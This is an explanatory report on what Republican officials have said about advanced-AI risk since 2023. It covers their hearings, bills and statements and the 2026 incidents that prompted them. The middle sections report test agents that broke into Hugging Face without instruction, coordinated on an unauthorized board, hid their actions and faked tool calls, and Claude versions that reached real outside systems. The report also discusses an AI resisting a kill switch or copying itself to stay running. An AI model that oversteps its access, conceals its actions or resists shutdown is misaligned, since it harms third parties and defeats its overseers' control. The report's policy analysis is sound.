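# What Republican Officials Have Said About the Risks of Advanced AI Since 2023, and What Came of It

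## The offices, terms and events behind the statements

Since 2023, Republican members of Congress, governors and federal officials have publicly discussed the chance that artificial intelligence could outgrow human control. Most of their party has meanwhile wanted American companies to build AI fast and under few rules. According to an Associated Press summary in CityNews's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), as of early December 2026 Republicans in Congress had called AI a priority but mostly supported innovation rather than safeguards, while a few had joined Democrats in proposals to slow development.

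### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a capable person. An example would be a single system that could keep a company's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software as well as the employees who do those jobs now. Officials use the term loosely, so two senators who both say AGI is three years away may mean quite different systems.

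Superintelligence means AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, for instance a system that designs drugs, proves theorems and plans military campaigns better than the best specialists in each. Since September 2026 President Donald Trump has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so his statements using the term may not be about AI that exceeds human ability.

People who worry about such systems have at least two separate concerns, loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a program might copy itself onto computers around the world and keep running after its developer has tried to switch it off. In catastrophic misuse, the AI does what its user wants, but the user wants to cause mass harm, as when a terrorist uses a model to help make a biological weapon.

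Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that misuse and loss of control have different causes. In his account, the risk of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The two risks also need different remedies. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens does little about a model that acts against its own developer. Once a user has instructions for making a pathogen, switching the model off does little to stop them.

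A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Mythos were examples in the summer of 2026. Legislators who want rules only for frontier models usually set thresholds for computing power, cost or revenue.

Two other terms come up often in statements from 2026. An AI agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or using websites. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems.

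### Who held power, and what each office can do

| Period | White House | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to January 2025 | Democratic (Joe Biden) | Republican | Democratic |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Republican (Donald Trump) | Republican | Republican |
| From January 2027 | Republican (Donald Trump) | Democratic | Democratic |

Republican senators who warned about AI in 2023 were in the minority. By 2025 their party held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so they could fairly be asked why no law had followed. Republicans lost both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 and will control them only until the new Congress meets in January.

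The president can act without Congress by signing an executive order, which instructs federal agencies. Each order has a number, appears in the Federal Register and cites the president's authority for it, as Ballotpedia notes in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. A president can issue an order quickly, but a successor can revoke it with a signature. An order cannot create new powers over private companies, so a president who wants to impose a duty on an AI developer needs an existing law that allows it. The president can also veto legislation, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

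Most bills in Congress go first to a committee, whose chair comes from the majority party. The chair decides which bills the committee takes up, calls hearings and can open inquiries. On 10 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who leads a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Scripps News reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, wrote to the company with his own demand the same day. Because his party was in the minority, Van Hollen chaired no committee that he could use to press his demand.

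A bill that leaves committee still needs a floor vote in each chamber, and either chamber's leader can stop it by not scheduling one. In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota, decides what comes up, but most bills then need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, so they need some Democratic support. In the House, the speaker, Mike Johnson of Louisiana, decides what comes up, and a simple majority is enough to pass a bill. In September 2026, Thune was working with Democrats on a bill against catastrophic AI risks, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*, but it was far from clear that Johnson would let any such bill reach a vote.

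Governors sign or veto the bills that state legislatures pass. State laws apply only within the state, but a company that sells the same model everywhere may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules across the country. This is why both sides care so much about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Congress can set a "floor", which lets stricter state laws stand, or a "ceiling", which does not. A president cannot preempt a state law by executive order alone, because preemption requires an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one. A "moratorium" here means a proposed federal ban on enforcing state AI laws for a set period, though some politicians also use the word for a halt to AI development, which is usually called a pause.

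### Where the party started

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. The order gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and required developers to share with the government the safety test results for "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could have military or other security uses. Defense One (2024) reported that Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some power over private industry for national defence.

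Fortune (2024) reported that Trump was soon telling campaign audiences he would do away with the order. The Republican Party (2024) then pledged in its platform, dated 8 July 2024, to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". In the same sentence, the party accused Biden of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and in the next it supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Those two sentences are the entire AI passage, and the order is the only thing they describe as dangerous. Convention delegates adopted the platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*.

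Trump kept the promise on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), revoked Biden's AI order, one of 78 orders and memoranda on its list. In the opening section, Trump gave reasons for revoking the whole list, including diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but none concerning AI.

Trump issued a second order on 23 January, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of that policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Accounts of the repeal often give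 the wrong date because a fact sheet from the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), attributes it to the second order. But the second order refers to Biden's as already "revoked", and Trump confirmed in a letter to Johnson that March that he had revoked it with the order of 20 January.

### July to September 2026

Most of the recent statements respond to events that began with a test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them cut off from the internet, but agents running on the models reached it anyway. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to the timeline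 in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and publicly disclosed the breach on 21 July.

Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it to achieve the goal the test had set them, as Geo News reported in *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026), and they coordinated with one another without human direction. OpenAI said that the breach had touched no customer data and that the test conditions were unlike those of its normal products. Officials who call the incident a loss of control can fairly point out that no person directed the attack and that OpenAI took about a week to notice it. Those facts do not settle whether people could have stopped the agents once they knew. Not everyone in the security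 industry was surprised. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, told Geo News that his own firm's agents already got similar results without the newest models. His account makes OpenAI's systems look less exceptional but hardly reduces the problem.

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed incidents, having reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three occasions on which versions of its model Claude had gained access to outside organisations' systems. The case differs from OpenAI's, though politicians tend to mention the two companies together. Claude had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that helped to run the tests, as CBS News explained in *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. It did not escape from a sealed environment. In each exercise Claude was told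 to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and it did so against real targets. By then OpenAI had found three more incidents. That same week more than 1,000 AI company staff, including Amodei, published a letter calling for tighter regulation.

All this reached a far larger public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. His central claim was that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Coxon was in a position to hear what insiders think, but his account does not establish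 that they are right. He was less fatalistic than many of those who quoted him. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reported that he thought agreements between American companies to slow down had become more viable since the Hugging Face attack, though heading off a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Four days later, on 12 September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach. He conceded that nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the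 internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. He wanted democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, but many of the replies from Washington ignored that point and responded as if he had demanded a full stop.

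The Straits Times reported in *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, agreed with Amodei within hours. Trump rejected the alarm on 14 September, the day Congress returned from recess.

### How far a statement commits the speaker

Officials have reacted to these events in hallway interviews, posts, speeches, bills and votes, which commit a politician to a position to very different degrees.

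A hallway answer is the least binding kind of statement. Reporters in the Capitol stop members on their way to a vote and choose the wording of the question, and the reply may last ten seconds. It can be more candid than any written statement, but a senator who says "we should look at that" has not promised to do anything.

The speaker or an aide chooses the words of a social media post, and they stay on the record. But a post doesn't change any rules, even when a president writes it, and it may not predict policy. On 14 September Trump posted that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needs. Later that month, however, he signed a voluntary accord, which included outside safety auditors, with the heads of six technology companies.

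A prepared speech takes more work because staff draft it and the speaker gives reasons as well as a conclusion. Opponents can also quote it years later. It shows what someone is willing to defend at length, but not what they would give up to achieve it, since a speech doesn't specify who must do what, by when and under what penalty.

A bill has such clauses once somebody has written them. When the Straits Times described the bipartisan Senate work on catastrophic risks in mid-September, no text had appeared, and announcing a bill without a text commits its backers to little more than a speech would. Publishing the text commits them to definitions and duties that others can criticize. Even then, sponsoring a bill takes little effort. Members introduce thousands of bills in each two-year Congress, most never get a hearing, and some sponsors never expected one. Any bill that has not become law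 when this Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again under Democratic chairs.

A recorded vote commits a member more firmly than any other kind of statement, because the member has to vote yes or no on a fixed text, under their own name. But when leaders put an AI provision in a thousand-page budget or defence bill, a yes vote may have nothing to do with AI, and a voice vote leaves no list of names. The clearest evidence is a roll call on a single AI provision, and Congress has held few of those.

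## What Republicans in Congress who warn of AI risk say

Republican members of Congress who call AI dangerous often mean different things by it, and news reports tend to count them together. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), for instance, named seven Republicans who differed with the president, but only one, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, described anything resembling doomsday.

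### Five separate claims

A member who warns about AI may be making any of these claims:

- AI carries serious risks of some kind.
- People may misuse AI to cause a catastrophe.
- AI systems may escape human control.
- AI may destroy humanity, or leave people with no say over their own future.
- Congress should therefore act.

A member can have one of these concerns without the others. A senator may fear that terrorists will misuse a model and still expect the model to follow instructions. People can lose control of a system without anyone being killed, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Either misuse or loss of control could in principle destroy humanity, so a member who mentions extinction has not yet said what would cause it.

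The claim about Congress is a judgement about government, and it depends only loosely on the other four. Some members want a law because of deepfakes or job losses alone. Others accept that the dangers are grave but would leave them to the companies or the president, or fear that American rules would mostly help China. Whether members take the risks seriously therefore does not reliably predict how they will vote.

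The table classifies members by their reported remarks. "Not raised" means only that the quoted remarks do not address the claim, and the member may well have a view on it.

| Member | Serious risks | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control | Destruction of humanity | Action by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sen. Mitt Romney, Utah (2024) | Yes | Yes | Not in his framework | Wanted limits on actions with "existential" consequences | Yes, federal oversight |
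| Sen. John Kennedy, Louisiana (2026) | Yes | Not raised | Yes, as a possibility | Hinted at | Yes, a kill switch |
| Sen. John Thune, South Dakota (2026) | "Potential consequential risks" | Not raised | Not raised | Did not endorse it when asked | Yes, with a "light touch" |
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri (2026) | Yes | Not raised | Wants formal testing for it | Does not know | Yes, testing and liability |
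| Sen. Thom Tillis, North Carolina (2026) | Yes | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised | After the industry has set its own rules |
| Reps. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick (2026) | Yes | Not raised | Yes, citing recent incidents | Not raised | Yes, quickly |
| Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, Florida (2026) | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised | Not raised | Yes, a special session |

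### Early statements, 2023 to 2025

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the first of a planned series of hearings on rules for AI. Democrats then controlled the Senate, so Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut chaired the hearing, and Hawley was the senior Republican. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticizing AI companies' claims.

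In the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Hawley opened by asking whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and power widely, or the atom bomb, whose consequences still haunt the world. "I don't know the answer to that question," he said, adding that he doubted anyone in the room did, because people had yet to decide how to use the technology. He wanted it to serve the liberty of Americans and "not for the power of the few".

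Hawley's grave comparison to the atom bomb was about what people would do with AI, and his opening statement did not discuss systems that act against their makers. His office's account of the hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), put election integrity and company liability in the headline. Company liability was still his main subject three years later.

Kennedy used more lurid language but did not assert that the danger was real. He asked the witnesses to assume three hypotheses "for the moment to be true". Two were that many members of Congress did not understand AI and that they might regulate it enthusiastically anyway and do harm. The third was that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, deliberately or by accident, use AI to "kill all of us and hurt us the entire time that we are dying".

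Kennedy presented the third hypothesis as an assumption for the sake of a question, though people sometimes quote it as his own prediction. He was asking each witness which two or three reforms they would make if "queen or king for a day". The hypothesis is also about people using AI, so it concerns misuse more than loss of control. Kennedy pushed hard for specifics. When Montgomery recommended transparency and governance, he asked what she meant, who would do the governing and under which rules. Marcus suggested a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, and an agency that could recall products. Kennedy called the safety review a good suggestion but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it.

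Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the senior Republican on the full committee, went much further in his proposals. He wanted an agency that could grant and revoke AI developers' licences, and compared this to nuclear power, where building a plant requires a licence. When Montgomery resisted a new agency, he told her he couldn't understand how anyone could do without one for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

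Graham's reasons came mostly from consumer law. He had watched social media companies escape lawsuits over harm to children, and he wanted people to be able to sue over AI as they could over a faulty ladder. He also asked whether a drone could select its own target, and Altman answered that it could but that "we shouldn't allow that". Graham did not base his argument on the risk of extinction, but he proposed a stronger regulator than most of the Republicans who have since talked about that risk.

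In April 2024, two Republicans, Romney and Jerry Moran of Kansas, joined Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, in a letter on what they called extreme risks from AI (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024). They proposed requiring developers of the most advanced future models to safeguard against the development of biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, with oversight by an agency or coordinating body. The accompanying release from Reed's office, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal only with such risks.

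The senators made a cautious request, writing that Congress "should consider" a permanent framework and that the letter was an attempt to start a dialogue. Permanence mattered because federal reporting duties for AI developers then rested on Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked nine months later.

All four dangers in the letter are weapons that someone would have to make or use deliberately. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit, has long argued that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the framework and asked the senators to extend it to autonomous systems that people struggle to control, because these could cause a catastrophe even when their users mean well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two years later are closer to that case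 than to the dangers on the senators' list.

Romney used broader language that June in an interview for Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). He said the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses that could lead to "existential, or health, or other serious consequences", and that he and others would like to see some. He did not explain how existential consequences would happen.

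He was speaking shortly after the Senate's AI working group published its report. Two of the group's four leaders were Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, and they had spent much of 2023 hosting closed forums with executives and researchers. Roll Call judged that the report largely sidestepped the threat to humans. Romney and his colleagues then turned their framework into a bill with Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office, gives the bill's name as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. The name suggests they thought an appeal to American dominance would win support. Romney retired in January 2025, and the bill expired with that Congress.

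The best-known Republican warning of summer 2025 came from Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a representative from Georgia, who wrote on X in June that nobody knew what AI would be capable of within ten years. She gave this as one reason for opposing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in that year's budget bill. She also admitted that she had voted for the bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

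### The MS NOW canvass of September 2026

In the week of 14 September 2026, after Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", reporters from MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) asked Republicans in the Capitol about the issue. More than a dozen said they took the risks of AI seriously. Raw Story reported on 18 September that MS NOW called this an unusually broad break with Trump and said most of the members acknowledged that his position shouldn't be the party's.

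The remarks behind the count varied. Tillis said, "It's not a hoax. It's a real thing," and added that anyone telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic and other leading companies had seen, presumably a reference to the summer's incidents. Ralph Norman of South Carolina said he did not regard the concerns as a hoax but did not name one that worried him. Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey thought lawmakers shouldn't be "cavalier". Nick Langworthy of New York argued, as Hawley did, that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology.

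Seven weeks before an election, Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". This was the sharpest remark in the canvass, but it was about the stance's popularity rather than AI itself. A senator who thought every warning about AI was nonsense could have said the same.

The word "hoax" is also ambiguous. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes Trump applying it to AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". Few Republicans who say "it's not a hoax" seem to mean that extinction is possible, though that is the literal meaning of their reply. Speaker Mike Johnson, defending the president, said the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in ten years, which leaves room for serious but lesser dangers. Van Drew or Norman could agree with Johnson and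 still belong in MS NOW's count.

The canvass can't show how common such views are in the party, because it is unknown how many members declined to answer or took Trump's side. A dozen or so members is about one in twenty of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress at the time. Reporters in a corridor speak to whoever stops, and members who agree with the president have less reason to stop. MS NOW and Raw Story also lean left, and their audiences like stories about Republicans contradicting Trump.

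The Senate Republicans' policy lunch on 15 September, in the middle of the uproar, may be a better sign of how much the members cared. Several senators said AI regulation had not come up there in any depth, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Other Republicans were openly scornful. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), published on the same site five days after its report on the canvass, describes Republicans who regarded the apocalyptic warnings as a money grab by AI companies. These members trusted the technology but not the firms that make it. Tillis took nearly the opposite view, citing Anthropic's findings as a reason for concern and wanting the industry to write the first rules.

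Tillis told Roll Call that he imagined "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which the industry would work out how to regulate itself and what it needed to ensure that companies breaking the rules faced consequences. Congress could then put some of those rules into law. He is among the Republicans who say most plainly that the danger is real, but he is also among the more patient about legislation. He was also retiring, which made it less politically risky for him to contradict the president.

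### Members of the House who asked for action

Three Republicans, Jay Obernolte of California, Scott Franklin of Florida and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, signed a more detailed warning that same week. They were among ten representatives who wrote to Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, on 15 September, asking the House to take up AI legislation at once. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the members described the recent incidents as "warning shots before true catastrophes occur".

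MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* describes the independent review the lawmakers cited, in which two research organisations, Redwood Research and METR, examined the agents behind the Hugging Face attack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and roughly 700 had joined the attack. The reviewers also found agents looking for ways to hide what they had done. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the reviewers evaluated, agents had successfully faked a tool call, which is the record of an agent using a program or other tool. The reviewers considered the faking small in scale.

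The ten members wrote that because OpenAI had failed to notice for about a week that its models had broken into another company, Congress could not rely on "clearly risky testing protocols" and on incidents that companies choose to report. Their argument for legislation rests on both the loss of control and OpenAI's delay in noticing it. They singled out harms to critical infrastructure, the financial system and other institutions Americans depend on, which fall well short of extinction.

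It was hard to tell how urgent Obernolte himself thought the matter was. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported that, the day before the date on the letter, he had told Axios he didn't know whether staying in Washington for more weeks in September would be "the catalyst" for AI legislation. That remark can be reconciled with the letter. He was the lead Republican on a House bill for frontier models, and he may have thought the bill lacked agreement, which a few more days in session would not produce. But the letter asked the House to move "immediately", and that week Johnson cancelled the Thursday votes and members left a day early for a recess that would last until after the midterms.

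The Straits Times reported that Luna wanted Congress to hold a special session on AI, which put her at odds with Johnson, who had just warned against emergency action. Her demand doesn't indicate which danger she had in mind or what law the session should pass.

Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas had gone further than either by sponsoring a bill with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to require a kill switch in powerful frontier models. A system that always followed instructions would not need a kill switch, so his sponsorship suggests that he takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

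### Kennedy and the "Terminator risk"

In 2023 Kennedy had asked about berserk people using AI. By September 2026 he was describing a danger from AI itself, and no longer as a hypothetical. He told MS NOW about "The Terminator risk", his name for the possibility that AI systems could become something like "an independent species" that might not share human values and would "no longer work for us".

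The film reference makes his hedges easy to miss. He said AI *could* evolve this way, that its values would not *necessarily* be ours, and that his bill was for products with "the potential" to do it. He gave no probability or date. In the *Terminator* films the machines try to exterminate humanity, so the comparison hints at extinction, but in his quoted remarks he went no further than disobedience. On the five claims, he asserts a possible loss of control, does not say what would follow, and wants Congress to act.

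He wanted any company selling such a system in America to have a kill switch. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) quotes him as saying this would let the company "turn the son of a b*tch off" when something went wrong. He insisted that the requirement would not put government in charge or affect innovation. RedState's writer, a conservative who found the species remark peculiar, replied that it sounded like the federal government telling a company how to make its products. That seems right, although the government already does this with cars and aircraft.

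A harder problem is that companies might discover late that a system had turned hostile, as OpenAI's slowness to notice the Hugging Face attack suggests. Kennedy wanted them to shut the system down as soon as they found out, but one with values of its own might resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere first. A kill switch is most useful against an AI that misbehaves without trying to stay on, and the AI in the film is not much like that.

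On the night of 16 September, Kennedy tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor through a procedure that requires every senator's consent. Rand Paul of Kentucky withheld his, calling it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day. Kennedy had made much the same point in 2023, when he worried that Congress would rush to regulate something it did not understand. He may have concluded since then that one narrow requirement was safe enough to rush, or that the danger had grown. He did not expect the bill to pass. He told Fox News Digital that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI, and RedState reported that he had predicted the bill's failure the day before. His estimate of his colleagues deserves some weight beside MS NOW's count of their opinions, because he was judging how they might vote.

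### Thune and the worst case

Thune's view matters more than any other senator's because, as majority leader, he controls which bills reach the Senate floor. On 14 September, reporters asked him whether AI posed an existential threat to humanity. According to Kight and colleagues, he answered, "I think there are some potential consequential risks associated with AI."

He had replaced "existential" with "consequential" and softened it further with "some" and "potential". He also said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me", and that the more advanced threats ought to be mitigated. But he remarked that there are always people who start a worst-case conversation, and he urged a "light touch", citing the race with China and the technology's huge upside. Taken together, his remarks show that he accepted that there are serious risks and some role for Congress, but declined to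 endorse the claim about extinction that the reporters had put to him.

Thune's record suggests he meant what he said about guardrails. He had chaired the Commerce Committee, which handles AI, and had worked on AI legislation for years. On the Saturday night before these remarks, hours after Amodei called for a slowdown, he spoke to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, about their bill. It would require frontier developers to guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version in 2024.

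It is unclear whether he felt any urgency. Although he sets the Senate's schedule, he told reporters on 15 September that he would see whether his own bill "gets any traction". Within a couple of days he told Fox News Digital that Democrats were "clearly" trying to politicize AI, that a bill was available, and that the obstacle to filing it came from Democrats.

That was partly true. Roll Call reported that Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and objected to overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Thune needed Democratic votes, so her objections mattered. But Republican resistance was at least as clear. Thune's deputy, John Barrasso of Wyoming, said he saw no solution that would get a vote in the time available, and cited other priorities. Kennedy had said that the caucus had no appetite for regulation,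 and a Republican had blocked the one AI safety bill that reached the floor that week. Thune had also called his bill the "right approach" without releasing its text, so no one could hold senators of either party to a position on it.

### Hawley, who does not know

Hawley has done more about AI than most Republicans who are surer of the danger. He and Blumenthal wrote a bill that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of adverse incidents, explicitly including loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that on 15 September 2026 the two were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on it. Hawley told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" so that it would continue. Five days earlier he had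 opened his inquiry into OpenAI.

Then, at his subcommittee's hearing on 30 September, he said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. MeriTalk reported that he wanted to discuss how to hold companies accountable for their products, and that he had heard enough "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us".

This is close to what he said in 2023, when he compared AI to the atom bomb but offered that as one of two possibilities and told the room he didn't know which was right. The testing bill is consistent with that uncertainty, since a government that already knew whether models could escape control would have less need to test them.

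On 30 September, Hawley was impatient with several AI executives who had warned of an existential threat and asked for regulation. By his account, they also wanted an exemption from antitrust law and a role in writing the rules. He said "No, no, no" to all of it. He suspected that a company that describes its product as uncontrollable is preparing an excuse for the damage the product does. He admitted that he didn't know about extinction, which allowed him to attack the companies without accepting or refuting their most dramatic claim.

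His alternative was a principle of ordinary product law, "if you break it, you pay for it". He gave the examples of an AI agent that crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank so that customers can't get their money. The reasoning is sound for harms of that size, because developers who expect to pay for reckless design have a motive to be careful. Hawley predicted that they would "pay a little bit more attention" when training their models.

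Liability is less effective against the most extreme harms, the ones Hawley says he is unsure about. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence once the possible damage exceeds the firm's value, and no one could sue after human extinction. If the executives' worst fears have even a modest chance of being right, liability alone is the wrong approach and the testing bill is the more important of his two proposals. Liability may be most of what is needed if those fears are wrong. Supporting both, as Hawley does, is reasonable given his uncertainty, but in late September he was focusing on liability.

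Two other Republicans at the hearing accepted less of the argument. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged concerns about AI but said the country must keep innovating and must not "fall behind China". Rick Scott of Florida repeatedly said the United States had to stay competitive.

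## The Republican arguments against new rules

Most Republicans who oppose new AI rules argue either that rules would give China the lead or that the companies asking for rules would profit from them, and few claim that the technology is harmless.

### The race with China

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, gave the best-known version of the China argument on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," he told Politico. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026), a newsletter post by a Democratic strategist, presented this line as Cruz's argument "in full" and replied that perhaps nobody should build killer robots.

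*Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*, from the Argentine news site El Destape, also reports Cruz's answer to the follow-up question. He said that China was setting no safety limits and that most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months. He argued that if the government shut down the American industry, China would catch up in six months and pull well ahead, leaving the United States without the tools to defend itself. He finished by saying there had to be a balance.

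His reasoning runs like this:

- The United States leads China in AI by only a few months.
- If the American government slows its own companies, China will not slow down, and will take the lead.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of carrying on at speed.
- The government should therefore not slow American companies.

Cruz has defended the premise about a Chinese lead on grounds of both defence and values. In June 2023 he told Politico that Chinese leadership in AI would be "profoundly dangerous" to national defence, according to NewsBusters' *Ted Cruz Sounds the Alarm* (2023). On his podcast in June 2026 he said that whichever country won, "their values will suffuse AI", and that Chinese AI would bring surveillance, propaganda and social control. Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026) also quotes him conceding that American technology companies would keep behaving badly, though he would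 still rather fight their excesses than a communist government's.

House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same premises to argue against acting quickly. He told CNN on 13 September that if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", The Straits Times reported. A session alone would not cause that, so Johnson seems to have assumed that it would produce a moratorium on development, which he told CNN he wanted to resist. The two House bills then getting the most attention, on frontier developers and on kill switches, would not have halted development.

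On NBC the same day he sounded more open. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that he would recall the House and schedule a vote "if we had a solution", and that he wanted guardrails "to ensure that AI doesn't run away". But no one had a solution. He said the companies disagreed about what the guardrails should be, and Congress knew less than they did. Cruz had said more bluntly in 2023 that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. Ignorance is a reason to get advice before legislating, whether or not China has an AI industry. When Johnson joined technology executives at the White House on 29 September, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

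Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, has drawn a different conclusion from the race with China. In March 2026 he, Johnson and three committee chairs said that Congress "must take action" to beat China by passing a national framework that would give innovators certainty. They also promised protections for consumers and children in the statement, which EIN Presswire published as *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*. Scalise has supported broad bans on state AI rules, according to NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Cruz also linked state AI laws to competition with China in June 2025, when he said that any Republican who voted to strip the moratorium on those laws from the budget bill would "give a massive gift to communist China", according to The Daily BS (2025). In the remarks quoted, neither man estimated how many months of its lead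 the United States would lose because of state laws.

### Whether the winner can control what it builds

Cruz had used the killer robots line before the Politico interview. In early 2025 he had Elon Musk on his podcast and asked how likely it was that machines would take over, as in the *Terminator* films. According to GovTech, Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. Cruz replied that America was in a race with China, and that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Gigafact's *Ted Cruz*, a raw transcript of the exchange, shows that he said this right after Musk's estimate and then asked how likely America was to win.

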